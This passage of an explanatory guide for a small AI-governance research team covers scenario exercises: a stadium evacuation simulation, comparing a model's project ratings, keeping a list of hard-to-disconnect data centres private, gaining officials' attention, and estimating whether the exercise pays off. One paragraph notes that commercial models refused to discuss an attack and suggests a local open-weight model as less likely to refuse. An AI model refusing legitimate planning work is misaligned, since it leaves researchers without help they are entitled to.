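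The discovery about the exit is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the simulated people behaving realistically. It follows from the layout of the stadium, and anyone can check it on a map. Advice about how to word an announcement would depend on how real people react under fire, which the simulation got wrong. Li and colleagues had no control group, so the planners might have found the same problem by studying the map for an hour. Three of the five planners had also helped to shape the system. The simulation ran on a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might behave more realistically, though that would need testing.

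The three researchers could test a model on their own problem. They have 12 ratings, each with written reasons. If they ask a model for the same ratings without showing it theirs, they can compare its disagreements with their own. If it gives verification research a 5 in Fast Rivalry, its reasons might include a use they missed, or might rest on a misreading of the scenario. The reasons are worth reading, but the model's rating shouldn't count as a fourth expert's. The researchers also can't learn from it what officials would do with their research, which is what they most need to know.

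### Secrecy and access to decision-makers

Scenario work can create risks of its own. Researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis worry in *AI Clarity* that detailed scenarios might reveal faster ways to build advanced AI or attract investment to it. They plan to publish general insights more freely than technical details, and to protect any sensitive data they hold. An emergency plan poses a more immediate risk, because a list of data centres that nobody could disconnect in time would also help an attacker.

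Deciding who may see what is easier before anyone writes a draft. The researchers could publish their method, their ratings and most of their reasons, and give the list of weaknesses only to people who can fix them. They should also be careful about pasting the list into a commercial language model. An open-weight model on their own computer would keep the text private. It would also be less likely to refuse to discuss an attack, whereas the models that Hugging Face first tried did refuse.

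Secrecy also has a cost, since fewer people can find mistakes. Two or three trusted outsiders should read whatever the group withholds.

Getting decision-makers' attention may be harder than keeping secrets. Buhl thought the ideal team would be trusted, well connected and seen as fairly neutral, which few new groups are. Even Wack's team, which worked inside Shell, struggled at first to change most managers' decisions. A small group can improve its chances by finding one person who has a decision to make and asking what result would change it. If nobody will answer, the group should use the method for its own choices instead of writing recommendations for others.

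### When direct work is better

Sometimes the researchers should skip the exercise. If one project is best in every plausible future, they can choose it without further analysis. If a government consultation closes in three weeks, they should probably spend the time writing their response. And if they can easily switch projects after a month, they may learn more by trying one than by rating it.

In other cases they can estimate whether the exercise is worth the time. Three people have 36 person-months in a year, and a one-month exercise for two of them uses 2, leaving 34 for the work itself. Suppose they would otherwise choose reporting rules, which average 5.25, and the exercise will show whether the uncertain rating is 2 or 5. If it is 5, they will switch to verification research, which then averages 5.75. The exercise is worth the time only if the chance of a 5 is above about 62 percent.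 If the exercise takes a week instead of a month, the chance only has to be above about 15 percent.
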